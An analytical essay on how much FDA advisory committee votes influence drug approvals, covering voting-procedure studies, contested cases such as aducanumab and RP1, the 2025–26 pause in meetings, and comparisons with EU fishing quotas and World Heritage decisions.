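Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, tried to estimate the influence of committee advice, using data on drug and device approvals in 1997–2006. They looked at the proportion of members who voted for approval, not only at which side won. They found that when a larger proportion favoured approval, the FDA was more likely to approve a drug, and it approved both drugs and devices sooner.

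We would expect the FDA to follow a 12 to 1 vote more often than a 7 to 6 vote whether or not committees persuade it. A more lopsided vote should be more persuasive, but even if votes had no influence, a drug with excellent trial results would win more of them and also get through the FDA's own review more easily. Researchers can adjust for the type of drug or the size of the company, but not easily for how convincing the evidence looked to an expert.

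The same problem affects the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the FDA departs less often from united committees. Tian Heong Chan of Emory University and Panos Markou of the University of Virginia report a similar pattern in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of meetings from 1999 to 2016. The FDA followed 97.4 percent of unanimous recommendations, compared with 81.8 percent of those with only majority support. Unanimity may put pressure on the agency, or it may be a sign that the case was easy.

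Lavertu and Weimer also examined why the FDA consults committees and whether it worries about the delay, but their data on these questions covered only approved applications. Including the applications that the FDA refused could change their results on consultation considerably.

Another approach is to ask whether consulting a committee leads to better decisions. In a study described by Daval and Kesselheim, Susan Moffitt, a political scientist at Brown University, examined new drugs approved between 1986 and 2009. Drugs that had gone to a committee had fewer safety problems after approval, if the committee had few or no conflicts of interest. This result is more useful than a follow rate because it concerns what happened to patients. But the FDA chose which drugs to send to committees, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

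### A model built from meeting transcripts

Canen and Iaryczower set out to measure how good the committees' advice is. They collected 803 questions and 10,390 votes from 361 meetings held between 2007 and March 2020. Committee members have to explain their votes, so the researchers could use a statistical model to find the words and phrases associated with yes and no votes. They then divided the presenters' speech into batches of 300 terms and scored each batch by how favourable it sounded.

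They used the scores in a model of how a committee learns. A product either deserves approval (state A) or does not (state B), and members do not know which. If p is the probability that it deserves approval, the model expresses the committee's belief as the log odds, θ = log(p / (1 − p)). Each new batch of speech, s, changes that belief according to Bayes' rule:

θ(new) = θ(old) + log[Pr(s | A) / Pr(s | B)]

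θ rises when members hear speech that is more likely in a presentation about a good product than a bad one, and falls when the reverse is true. A member votes yes if θ is above a personal threshold. Members who are more worried about approving a bad product have higher thresholds. The committee keeps asking questions until enough members want to stop. For 14 of the 15 committees, the best estimate was that all members had to want to stop.

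Canen and Iaryczower estimated that, in a typical case, seven of the committees would make the correct recommendation more than 80 percent of the time, while four would do so less than half the time. These four had roughly as good information as the others, but their members leaned heavily in one direction. Such a committee might endorse nearly every good product and also most of the bad ones. Cutting the time for discussion usually made recommendations much less accurate.

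That last result is relevant to influence because if the committee learned nothing at the meeting, the FDA would have little reason to change its mind afterwards. But the model includes only the committee's vote. For the FDA's response, Canen and Iaryczower cite a government database in which the agency fully followed 84 percent of recommendations and partly followed another 10 percent.

The model also assumes that members learn only from what presenters say aloud. FDA staff hear the same presentations, so in the model the committee has no facts that the agency lacks. But a cardiologist on a committee may know from practice how patients take a drug, and such knowledge may be the most valuable thing an outside expert can offer. The accuracy estimates are also limited, because a recommendation counts as "correct" if it matches the state in the model, which the researchers inferred from speech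 and did not check against how the product later performed.

The National Bureau of Economic Research's project page, *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, describes two further papers that could fill some of these gaps. One uses chance differences in who sat on each committee to study how rules requiring diverse membership affect deliberation. The other uses the later performance of approved products to judge the committees' decisions. Neither is meant to estimate how a vote changes what the FDA does, though chance differences in membership could help estimate that effect.

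### The switch to simultaneous voting

The FDA moved all its committees to simultaneous voting in August 2007, a year before it finalised the guidance. Researchers can learn more from this change than from ordinary differences between votes, because the committees did not choose it and it was unrelated to any particular drug.

Chan and Markou compared votes before and after the switch, using 1,091 questions from 563 meetings. These are their main results, with those below the first row covering new drugs only:

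| | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 45% | 26% |
| Drugs the committee recommended | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Recommended drugs the FDA approved | 70 of 78 (90%) | 145 of 155 (94%) |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (9%) | 5 of 145 (3%) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |

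A boxed warning is the most serious safety warning that the FDA puts on a label.

The share of unanimous votes fell by almost half. After adjusting for differences in the products, questions and members, Chan and Markou estimated a smaller fall, from 45 to 32 percent. They attribute about half of this smaller fall to better discussions. Members who know they won't see anyone else's vote before casting their own have more reason to ask what their colleagues think. After the switch, members asked one another more questions, shared speaking time more evenly and discussed a wider range of subjects.

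The FDA approved 90 percent of recommended drugs before the new procedure and 94 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If officials had been following their committees because of the pressure of a unanimous vote, the rate should have fallen when unanimity became rarer. This is only weak evidence that unanimity in itself does not influence the FDA, because officials knew about the new procedure and may have concluded that an 11 to 2 vote now meant as much as a 13 to 0 vote had meant before.

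An old unanimous vote, such as 13 to 0 in 2005, did contain less information than 13 independent opinions would have. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the same switch to estimate how often members copied one another. They concluded that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that members actually did so in 9 percent of the votes cast in turn.

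*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of a heart-device panel's meetings from 1997 to 2005, seems to contradict this. It reports that members who voted later were more likely to be in the minority (p=0.018), whereas copying should have made that less likely. Both findings can be true, because the device study included only divided votes and would have left out any meeting where members copied one another until the vote was unanimous.

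Chan and Markou also think that the advice improved, since fewer of the drugs that committees recommended were later withdrawn or given boxed warnings. The fall in boxed warnings remained statistically significant after they allowed for the shorter time that newer drugs had been on sale. The fall in withdrawals did not, which is unsurprising with only 11 withdrawals in total. No committees kept the old procedure, so other changes at about the same time, including tighter rules on conflicts of interest, could explain some of the improvement. Every drug in the comparison had also passed the FDA's own review, so a more careful review after 2007 could have produced much the same results.

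### Members' financial ties

Members' financial ties to companies offer another possible test of influence. If a tie leads a member to vote for a drug they would otherwise have opposed, the vote has changed for a reason unrelated to the drug's quality. If such votes also led to more approvals, that would suggest the FDA was responding to the votes themselves.

The test works only if financial ties change votes, and the evidence for this is mixed. The largest study, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), examines the votes of 1,379 members. Daval and Kesselheim report its finding that members whose only financial tie was to the company that made the drug were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties. The difference was larger when the committee was divided. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted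 much like those with none.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, also studied drug committees and did not find a difference between members with a conflict by the FDA's definition and members without one. According to the figures that Daval and Kesselheim cite for 1997–2012, members with a conflict cast 12 percent of the votes and favoured approval 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent for the other members. This may be consistent with Pham-Kanter, because the FDA's definition does not separate members with ties to one company from those with ties to several.

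A member's role made a bigger difference. Consumer representatives had 25 to 30 percent lower odds of voting for approval than permanent experts without conflicts, and patient representatives had 26 to 54 percent higher odds. The FDA decides how many of each to invite, so it could affect the result of a close vote without choosing anyone with a financial interest.

Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that the people with links to industry may also be those with the most relevant expertise. Daval and Kesselheim describe a sample of 16 meetings from 2005 and 2006 in which the members who needed a conflict waiver had published slightly more and had slightly more experience than the others. If these members vote differently, it could be because they know more about the drug.

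Committee members' conflicts of interest seldom seem to change the result of a vote, even where they affect individual votes. A study of meetings in 2001–2004 found a weak association between conflicts and individual votes, which did not change the overall outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review of research published up to November 2024, describes the evidence on members as mixed. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who spoke at meetings. Their odds of supporting the drug were three to six times higher if they had a financial conflict. Because members' conflicts changed so few recommendations, researchers cannot learn much about how the FDA would have responded to recommendations changed in this way.

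### Designs that would measure influence

The FDA could test most directly whether the advice had an effect by asking the official responsible for the drug to record, before the committee meets, whether the agency would approve it on the current evidence and how confident they are. The official would answer the same questions again soon after the vote, before the company could send in new data.

Suppose the FDA recorded a provisional decision on each of 100 drugs before the committee voted. The decision matched the vote on 80 drugs, and the FDA kept all 80 decisions. On the other 20, it switched to the committee's position eight times and kept its own 12 times. The follow rate would be 88 percent, the same as the real one, and the committee would have changed eight decisions, or 40 percent of those where it disagreed with the agency. The follow rate would also be 88 percent if the provisional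 decision had matched the vote on 88 drugs and the FDA had never changed its mind, but then the committee would have changed nothing.

This method has weaknesses. Officials might become attached to an answer once they had written it down, which would make the advice look less influential than it normally is. They might also guess how the committee would vote and adjust their provisional decision to match. Patients' testimony or press coverage could also change their minds on the same day as the vote. A dated record would still rule out many possibilities the present data leave open.

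The FDA's briefing documents are a partial substitute, since they often make the staff's doubts clear before the meeting. A researcher could classify each document as favourable or unfavourable and test whether the committee's vote still predicted the decision. However, the staff who write these documents do not always make the final decision. For example, the FDA approved RP1 over the objections of agency scientists.

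A second design would assign members to meetings at random from a pool of qualified experts. Some panels would happen to be more lenient than others, for reasons unrelated to the drug. The effect of a yes vote would then be

effect = (difference in the FDA's approval rate) / (difference in the rate of yes votes)

with both differences taken between lenient and strict panels. If lenient panels voted yes on 75 percent of drugs and strict ones on 65 percent, and the FDA approved 80 and 76 percent of those drugs, the effect would be 4/10. A yes vote would raise the chance of approval by 40 percentage points for drugs whose result depended on who was on the panel.

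The FDA holds too few votes for this experiment to be practical. Detecting a difference between 80 and 76 percent reliably (with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level) would take about 3,400 votes. The FDA held 219 votes on new drugs in the 12 years that Daval and colleagues studied, so at that rate the experiment would last more than 180 years. The agency would also have to stop choosing temporary members for their knowledge of a particular disease.

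Close votes could be used to test whether advice has an effect without changing the procedure. A drug that wins by 7 to 6 is probably about as good as one that loses by 6 to 7, so a large difference in their approval rates would suggest that winning a majority affects the FDA's decision. But very few votes are this close, and the FDA also sees the full count and may treat both results as a divided committee. If it approved the two drugs equally often, this would show only that it pays little attention to which side narrowly won. The members' arguments might still have changed its decision.

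The FDA could also choose at random which borderline applications go to a committee, to learn whether consultation changes its approval rate. But a committee might persuade the agency to approve some drugs and not to approve others, and if these effects cancelled out, the approval rate would not change.

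## Contested FDA decisions and the agency's choice of when to ask

Without experiments of this kind, the next best evidence of influence comes from individual cases, especially those where the committee, the FDA's staff and the official in charge did not all agree. The table lists six cases.

| Product | Disease | Committee's vote | FDA staff before the vote | FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
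| Eteplirsen | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | April 2016: 7–3 against full approval, 8–5 against accelerated approval | Reviewers opposed | Accelerated approval, September 2016 |
| Aducanumab | Alzheimer's disease | November 2020: 10–0 against | Divided | Accelerated approval, June 2021 |
| Zusduri | Bladder cancer | May 2025: 5–4 against | Doubtful | Approval, June 2025 |
| Blenrep | Multiple myeloma | July 2025: 5–3 and 7–1 against, for two drug combinations | Doubtful | Approval of one combination, October 2025 |
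| RP1 | Melanoma | July 2026: 10–3 in favour | Opposed | Accelerated approval, August 2026 |
| Deramiocel | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | July 2026: 9–3 against | Opposed | Refusal, November 2026 |

### Approvals after negative votes

Sarepta, the maker of eteplirsen, relied mainly on a trial of 12 boys. The FDA's reviewers thought the drug raised levels of dystrophin, the muscle protein these patients lack, by too little to matter. The committee voted against it on both questions. BioWorld (2019) reported that one member had meant to vote for accelerated approval, but his vote would only have narrowed the result to 7–6 against. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled the reviewers because she considered the rise in dystrophin reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Robert Califf, then the commissioner, let her decision stand.

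The FDA later gave accelerated approval to three similar Duchenne drugs. In July 2026, almost ten years after the eteplirsen decision, the FDA (2026) said that the clinical benefit of all four drugs was still unverified.

The advisory committee opposed approving eteplirsen, as did the FDA reviewers who had studied the drug most closely, but the official with the final say approved it. A follow rate treats the FDA as a single decision-maker, so it does not show this disagreement within the agency.

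Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, which it later sold as Aduhelm, because they seemed to be failing, but a later analysis found a benefit in one of them. The FDA's clinical reviewers found that trial persuasive, but its statistician did not. Ten committee members voted that it was not reasonable to treat the trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. The FDA then approved aducanumab on the grounds that it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency judged reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument.

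Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim (Schneider, 2022, *FDA’s adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*). He has also co-written much of the research on how the FDA uses its committees. In 2022 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials for drugs like aducanumab that had only accelerated approval. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so that trial never established whether the FDA or its advisers had been right.

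Every count would include aducanumab as a case where the FDA departed from its committee's advice, but the vote may still have had an effect. Before the committee met, the FDA was reviewing the drug for full approval. Afterward, it switched to accelerated approval, which required Biogen to run another trial. In response to the vote, the agency also publicly addressed the committee's concerns in detail, which it rarely does, according to Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*.

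The two approvals of 2025 were closer decisions. The advisory committee voted 5–4 against Zusduri, UroGen's treatment for a recurring bladder cancer. FDA staff had doubted that a trial without a comparison group could show how much the drug helped, because the disease's course varies so much. The agency approved it three weeks after the vote, citing the 78 percent of patients whose tumours had disappeared. If one member had switched sides, the same approval would have counted as agreement with the committee. An agency insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had prevented the FDA from recruiting temporary members who specialised in the diseases on that session's agenda. Officials could reasonably have given little weight to a 5–4 vote from a panel without those specialists.

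GSK wanted approval for Blenrep in two drug combinations. FDA staff were worried about frequent eye damage and doubted that GSK had found the right dose. The committee voted 5–3 against one combination and 7–1 against the other. The FDA approved only the first, and only for patients who had already had at least two other treatments, although GSK had asked for its use after one. Jefferies counted this as a departure from the committee's advice in its 2025 tally. But an official who took the advice seriously might have done roughly the same, since the FDA left out the combination with more votes against it and restricted the other. The staff's own doubts could also have led to this result.

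Approvals like these are uncommon. According to Craven, a study by Daval and colleagues in *Health Affairs* found that from 2010 through 2021, the FDA approved ten new drugs after a negative committee vote. In three of these cases, committee members doubted that a laboratory or imaging measure showed any real benefit to patients. The same doubt was central to the disputes over eteplirsen and aducanumab.

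### RP1 and deramiocel

RP1 is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into tumours. Every patient in Replimune's trial also received nivolumab, an established cancer drug. The FDA first refused to approve RP1 in July 2025, saying that without a comparison group it could not tell how much RP1 had contributed to the results. It refused again in April 2026, citing problems with the same trial and with the larger one meant to confirm the results.

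Doherty (2026), in *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma*, sets out the arguments the committee heard. Replimune reported that tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 33.6 percent of the 140 patients, compared with the 5 to 7 percent it would expect from continuing a drug like nivolumab alone. FDA staff replied that injections, biopsies and surgery made the shrinkage hard to measure. They excluded patients whose measured tumours had all been injected or who had no measurable tumours at the start. The remaining responses came to 15.7 percent of all 140 patients, or 24.7 percent of the 89 left. Replimune answered that 28.7 percent of patients had responded when it measured only uninjected tumours.

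Rao attributes the favourable vote largely to the lack of other treatments, testimony from patients and caregivers, and a confirmatory trial that was already well under way. These are reasons to accept uncertain evidence, but they do little to address the staff's criticism of the trial. Some members shared that criticism, and one said, "I just don't even understand the data," according to BioPharma Dive.

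A week later, the FDA's reviewers recommended accelerated approval (Liang, 2026, *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*). Their position had changed within days of the vote, so RP1 is the most likely example among the six of advice reversing a decision.

However, the FDA may have become more favorable to RP1 before the committee met. Replimune said the agency had become more collaborative after recent changes in its leadership (Dermatology Times, 2026). In May, two months before the vote, Replimune's shares rose by nearly 80 percent on news that it would apply a third time, so investors seem to have thought its chances had improved. If the new leaders already wanted to approve RP1, the committee gave them public support for a decision they would have made anyway. If the FDA had recorded a provisional decision in early July, we could tell whether the vote changed the outcome.

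In July 2025, the FDA refused to approve deramiocel, which Capricor makes from the heart cells of dead donors. BioSpace's *Capricor Plunges on FDA Rejection of DMD Cell Therapy* reported that Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines and cell therapies, had cancelled a planned committee meeting on it. Capricor returned with results from a trial of 106 patients, and this time the FDA held a committee meeting.

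Staff told the committee that the trial failed by the standards Capricor had set in advance. FDA's *BLA 125842 Deramiocel (CAP-1002)* (2026) compares the planned analysis with the one Capricor adopted after the blinded part of the trial ended. On a 42-point scale of arm function, treated patients did 0.66 points better than those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p=0.24). Capricor switched to the percentage change in the score, which gave p=0.029. The planned measure of the heart's pumping showed almost no difference (p=0.97), and Capricor's replacement, which ranked patients by how much they had changed, gave p=0.041. Staff also suspected that people running the trial could have guessed who was getting the therapy, because 42 percent of treated patients had hypersensitivity reactions, compared with 15 percent of those on placebo.

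The committee sided with the staff. The FDA was due to decide by August 22 but said it would extend the deadline once Capricor sent the additional data it was planning to submit, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on the FDA’s Review of Deramiocel* (2026). The agency refused to approve the therapy in November. Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, defended the integrity of the data and said both of the company's trials had met their main goals.

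pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* presents the refusal as the agency following its committee's lead. In the sense of a follow rate, that is correct. But the data integrity violations that the FDA alleged in November included breaches of blinding procedures and late changes to the analysis, according to Wu, and staff had raised both subjects in the documents they gave the committee before it voted. The case for refusal was therefore largely complete by then. The vote may have made the refusal easier to defend to patients' families, but the record does not show that it changed the outcome.

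The same committee considered deramiocel and RP1 on consecutive days. FDA staff opposed both products, the committee supported one, and the FDA sided with the committee each time. In these two cases, the votes predicted the decisions better than the staff's initial views did. But the products were quite different. Many patients who took RP1 saw their tumours shrink, whereas deramiocel missed the goals Capricor had set.

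### Drugs that never go to a committee

The FDA made its first three decisions on these two products, all refusals, without a committee vote. It decides on most new drugs without one, and this has become more common over time. According to the *Health Affairs* study, 55 percent of the new drugs approved in 2010 had gone to a committee first, compared with 59 percent in 2011 and 6 percent in 2021. Drug committee meetings of all kinds fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The pandemic may account for part of the low figures in 2021, but the study describes a decline over the whole decade.

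Because the FDA can choose when to consult an advisory committee, it can also stop consulting one after an unwelcome vote. Schneider recounts how this happened with Covid boosters. In September 2021 a committee voted against a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for everyone aged 16 and over. The FDA then asked about a third dose for people over 65 or at high risk, a question that had not been on the agenda, and the committee voted yes. In November and December the agency extended eligibility for the third dose without convening the committee again. Daval and two colleagues, whose proposals Schneider reports, thought the FDA had reasonable grounds for these decisions but complained that its changing use of the committee left people unsure of the committee's purpose.

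In early 2022, the FDA approved boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine committee. One critic, Marty Makary, a surgeon who later became FDA commissioner, called the decision "a slap in the face to science".

### The pause of 2025 and 2026

The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and that September, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. In September, George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, told an industry meeting that the FDA "would like to get away" from committee votes on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

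Tidmarsh gave two main reasons. He said the meetings took an enormous amount of work by the company and the FDA, and that the FDA could spend that time on questions that affect many drugs, such as what a Duchenne trial should measure. He also said the meetings were redundant because the FDA had started to publish its complete response letters, which outsiders previously had to request under freedom of information law.

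Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, welcomed the letters but replied that they explain a refusal after the fact, whereas a committee meeting lets outsiders comment before the agency decides. Califf said FDA staff find it extremely useful to hear other experts' views before making a final decision. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, added that committee members may ask questions that neither the company nor the agency has thought of. The drug industry's trade association also called the committees an important resource, even though its members do much of the work that Tidmarsh wanted to spare companies.

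The critics make the stronger argument about redundancy. Publishing letters can replace a meeting's role in informing the public about a refusal, but it cannot replace advice. Tidmarsh's point about general questions is stronger, since one discussion of how to measure Duchenne could guide several companies. But that would not have been enough for deramiocel, because even if experts had agreed on the right measure years earlier, someone would still have had to judge what it meant that Capricor changed its measure after the trial.

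Tidmarsh later appeared to retract the comments and left the FDA in November. By then the agency had stopped holding meetings on drug applications. The last had been in July 2025, when a committee voted 10–1 that Otsuka and Lundbeck had not shown that Rexulti worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The FDA rejected that use in September. The next meeting on a drug application was on April 30, 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026). Vaccine advisers met twice during the gap, but only to choose strains for seasonal vaccines.

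Policy may not explain the whole gap. Kristina Capiak, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, told BioSpace that staff shortages, stricter rules on industry ties and repeated leadership changes had probably contributed, because meetings take months to plan. By the time the meetings resumed, the drug centre had its fifth head in 16 months.

### Hand-picked panels

In the summer of 2025 the FDA also began holding what it called expert panels. The first two concerned hormone therapy for menopause and the use of antidepressants during pregnancy. Craven (2026), in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, reports how Daval and Kesselheim distinguished these panels from advisory committees. The FDA picked the speakers for a single event and did not screen them for conflicts of interest. The speakers gave short talks in turn and did not discuss or vote on questions from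 the agency. Diana Zuckerman, who runs the National Center for Health Research and attended the hormone panel, told KFF Health News that the public had no chance to review documents or comment.

Before the panel met, Makary already wanted to remove the boxed warning from hormone therapy. When the FDA asked manufacturers in November to remove it, he said the change was based on the panel. Daval and Kesselheim concluded that the agency was seeking advice after it had already decided.

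Daval and Kesselheim also argue that the panels may be unlawful. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets rules on notice and public access, applies when people give advice as a group and not as a collection of individuals. The FDA says on its website that panellists may offer their own recommendations, and Daval and Kesselheim suspect the agency chose this wording to stay outside the Act. They think a court could disregard the wording, because the panels seem designed to pass for real committees. They also point out that the law requires committees on new drugs to meet regularly, so the FDA may not be free to stop convening them.

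Genevieve Kanter, who studies the FDA at the University of Southern California, agreed that the panels are probably unlawful but doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing. A successful lawsuit might force the agency to publish documents and screen for conflicts of interest, but the agency could still use panels to justify decisions it had already made.

### The position at the end of 2026

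The committees are meeting again, but their position is not settled. They voted on at least five drugs and vaccines between April and July 2026. In September the FDA called them a "cornerstone" of its work when it announced a nationwide search for new members. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported in July that the acting commissioner had backed away from some of the previous commissioner's policies.

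More meetings do not guarantee independent advice. In July a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). RAPS reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before that meeting.

The revival also depends on leaders who may not stay, and the next commissioner could stop the meetings again. Gardner (2026) reported on December 1, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that the agency was getting another temporary head and that some analysts expected it to have no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term.

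### Why the follow rate can stay high while review disappears

A follow rate covers only the decisions on which a committee voted, so it can leave out most approvals. According to the *Health Affairs* study, the FDA approved 482 new drugs from 2010 through 2021. Committees had endorsed 104 of them and opposed ten, and the other 368 had not gone to a committee. Committees had therefore supported 91 percent of the approved drugs they reviewed, but only 22 percent of all approved drugs.

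The share of all decisions that follow a committee's advice is

share following advice = share reviewed × follow rate

If the follow rate stays at 88 percent while the share of drugs reviewed by committees drops from 55 to 6 percent, the share of decisions that follow committee advice drops from 48 to 5 percent, a decline that the follow rate alone would not show. This is only an illustration, because the figures for the share reviewed exclude refused drugs.

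The choice of cases can also raise the follow rate. Suppose the FDA has 100 decisions to make, a committee would disagree with it on 20 of them, and the agency never changes its mind. If it consults on all 100, the follow rate is 80 percent. If it consults on only 30 and avoids most of the disputes, so that the committee disagrees on just three, the rate is 90 percent. The FDA makes the same 100 decisions either way, but the second rate leaves out 17 of the 20 disagreements.

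If the agency consulted only on its hardest cases, the rate could fall instead. With 12 disagreements among the 30, it would be 60 percent. The FDA did hold few meetings in 2025, and it followed its committees in only four of seven cases. The follow rate therefore can't be used to tell whether review is becoming rarer. No rate could be calculated for the nine months without a vote on a drug application, and that gap would have barely affected an average over several years.

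RP1 and deramiocel show the same problem on a small scale. The FDA made five decisions on the two therapies, three without a committee vote and two that matched a committee vote, so its follow rate is 100 percent. If the FDA had consulted the committee before first refusing RP1, and the members had voted as they did a year later, that refusal would have counted as a departure from the committee's advice.

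Daval and colleagues want the FDA to publish its criteria for sending drugs to a committee and to commit to seeking advice on certain kinds of decisions, such as accelerated approvals. If the agency does not, they suggest Congress set a minimum. Outsiders could then count the drugs that met the criteria but never reached a committee, and report that number next to the follow rate.

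## Follow rates in other government advisory systems

Fisheries ministers in the European Union have less control than the FDA over when they receive advice. Every year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, assesses the most important commercial fish stocks and recommends a maximum catch for each. The ministers then negotiate the legally binding limits over about three days, and usually set them higher than ICES recommended.

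### Fishing limits

In *Landing the blame*, Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) collected about 3,000 catch limits that the EU set between 2001 and 2015, and could compare about half of them with ICES advice. Roughly seven in ten of those exceeded the advice, so the follow rate was about 30 percent, compared with 88 percent for the FDA and its drug committees. *Fisheries mismanagement*, an overlapping study of 11 stocks from 1987 to 2011, similarly found that ministers exceeded the advice in 68 percent of decisions, by an average of 33 percent.

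Carpenter and colleagues counted a catch limit as following the advice if it was at or below the catch ICES recommended, because ICES recommends a ceiling and not a target. This is reasonable, but it means that a limit counts as agreement even when ministers set it far below what ICES thought safe.

The follow rate also doesn't measure how far ministers exceeded the advice. By weight, the EU's catch limits were 33 percent above the advice in 2001 and 7 percent above it in 2015, but the share of limits that exceeded the advice stayed at about seven in ten.

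The share has probably fallen since. *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas* puts it at six in ten across 2001–2019. In 2019 alone, it was 55 of 120 limits, or 46 percent, according to a count by the New Economics Foundation, the British think tank where Carpenter worked. Saving Seafood reported that count in *UK, Denmark, Ireland quotas well in excess of scientific advice* (2019).

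Because catch limits are quantities, researchers can measure how far ministers moved towards the advice as well as whether they reached it. When ICES recommends a cut, a simple measure is

share of the cut adopted = (last year's limit − new limit) / (last year's limit − advised limit)

Suppose last year's catch limit was 10,000 tonnes and the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) recommends 6,000. Ministers who choose 7,000 have adopted three-quarters of the recommended cut, while ministers who choose 10,000 again have adopted none of it. A follow rate counts both decisions as departures, but the share of the cut adopted separates a partial response from no response. That share does not prove influence, since ministers might have lowered the limit anyway after fishermen reported poor catches.

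The same arithmetic gives a baseline follow rate for ministers who ignore the advice. Suppose ICES recommends cuts for 60 of 100 stocks and the same catch or more for the other 40. Ministers who simply repeated last year's limits would have a follow rate of 40 percent. If stocks recovered and ICES recommended only 30 cuts, their follow rate would rise to 70 percent. Some European stocks did begin to recover during the period Carpenter and colleagues studied, so part of the later improvement may have come from ICES recommending fewer cuts.

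### Why ministers exceed the advice

A smaller catch reduces fishermen's income in the year of the cut, while the benefit of a larger stock comes later. EU fishing was worth €6.8 billion and employed about 145,000 people when Carpenter and colleagues wrote. After the negotiations, ministers have to defend the result to the industry at home. Carpenter and colleagues quote John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, who said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

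The countries that faced the largest advised cuts also received catch limits furthest above the advice. ICES advice implied the deepest cuts for Spain and Portugal, whose limits were 37 percent above it. Finland's were 10 percent above. The advised change accounted for a little over half of the variation in this excess among the 15 countries (r² = 0.56). Carpenter and colleagues also cite an earlier study covering 1984–1992, which found that ministers complied well only when the proposed changes were small.

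This is probably evidence that ministers follow advice less when it is more burdensome, but ministers who ignored the advice would produce much the same pattern. If they repeated the previous year's limits everywhere, the excess would be largest where ICES had recommended the deepest cuts. The correlation shows that countries did not make the full reductions, but not whether their ministers weighed the advice and found it too burdensome.

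Negotiating with more parties may also make cuts harder to agree on. Where countries outside the EU held more than a third of the catch, the limits exceeded the advice by 24 percent on average. Carpenter and colleagues had little data on these agreements, and they sometimes used averages from other years to estimate the EU's share.

Advice on a single stock can be hard to follow because boats fishing for a healthy species often catch a depleted one in the same net. A limit of zero for the depleted species could stop them from fishing for the healthy one too. A British minister told Parliament that the limits set above ICES's headline advice for 2026 included some for severely depleted stocks that boats may land only as accidental catch. This problem doesn't explain a follow rate of 30 percent across 47 species, however.

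### Britain's official count

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and now negotiates many of its catch limits with the EU, Norway and other countries. The government pays its own marine science agency to assess whether these limits follow ICES advice. Gilmour and Bell (2026), in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, found that 31 of 79 limits for 2026 (39 percent) were in line with the advice, 46 were not, and two could not be scored. The number in line with the advice was 27 in 2020 and 36 in both 2024 and 2025.

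Limits passed much more often when ICES had enough data to estimate the maximum sustainable yield, roughly the largest catch that a stock can support indefinitely. ICES has enough data for most stocks, and limits on these passed in 28 of 59 cases (47 percent). Where ICES had too little data and gave precautionary advice, only 3 of 20 passed (15 percent). Negotiators may have been less willing to accept a cut based on thin evidence. The precautionary advice may also have called for deeper cuts, and their cost could explain the gap just as well.

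The British test is stricter than the one Carpenter and colleagues used. Catch limits often cover a different area from the stock that ICES assessed. In those cases, a limit at or below the advice can still fail if countries caught more than ICES advised in at least two of the last three years with data, unless the negotiators recorded measures to prevent excess catches. Because the result depends partly on earlier catches, the test is more useful for judging whether fishing is sustainable than for judging whether negotiators followed advice.

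How often Britain appears to follow its scientists depends a good deal on the test used. The minister told Parliament that 18 stocks had limits above ICES's headline advice, while Gilmour and Bell recorded 46 failures. The figures are compatible because the minister was describing one set of negotiations and promised a full assessment of all of them.

### World Heritage sites

The World Heritage Committee, made up of 21 countries, decides which places go on UNESCO's World Heritage List. Two expert organisations evaluate nominations first: the International Union for Conservation of Nature for natural sites, and the International Council on Monuments and Sites for cultural ones. The conservation group WWF reports that 46 percent of the Committee's decisions on natural and mixed nominations since 2014 went against the experts' advice. The implied follow rate of 54 percent excludes purely cultural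 sites, which make up most of the List.

When the Committee departs from the experts' advice, it usually does so by listing a site they thought unready or unsuitable. Deals between countries to overturn recommendations became much more common at the Committee's 2010 meeting in Brasília. WWF accepts that some changes may correct technical mistakes, but it attributes many to political trades members make outside the formal sessions.

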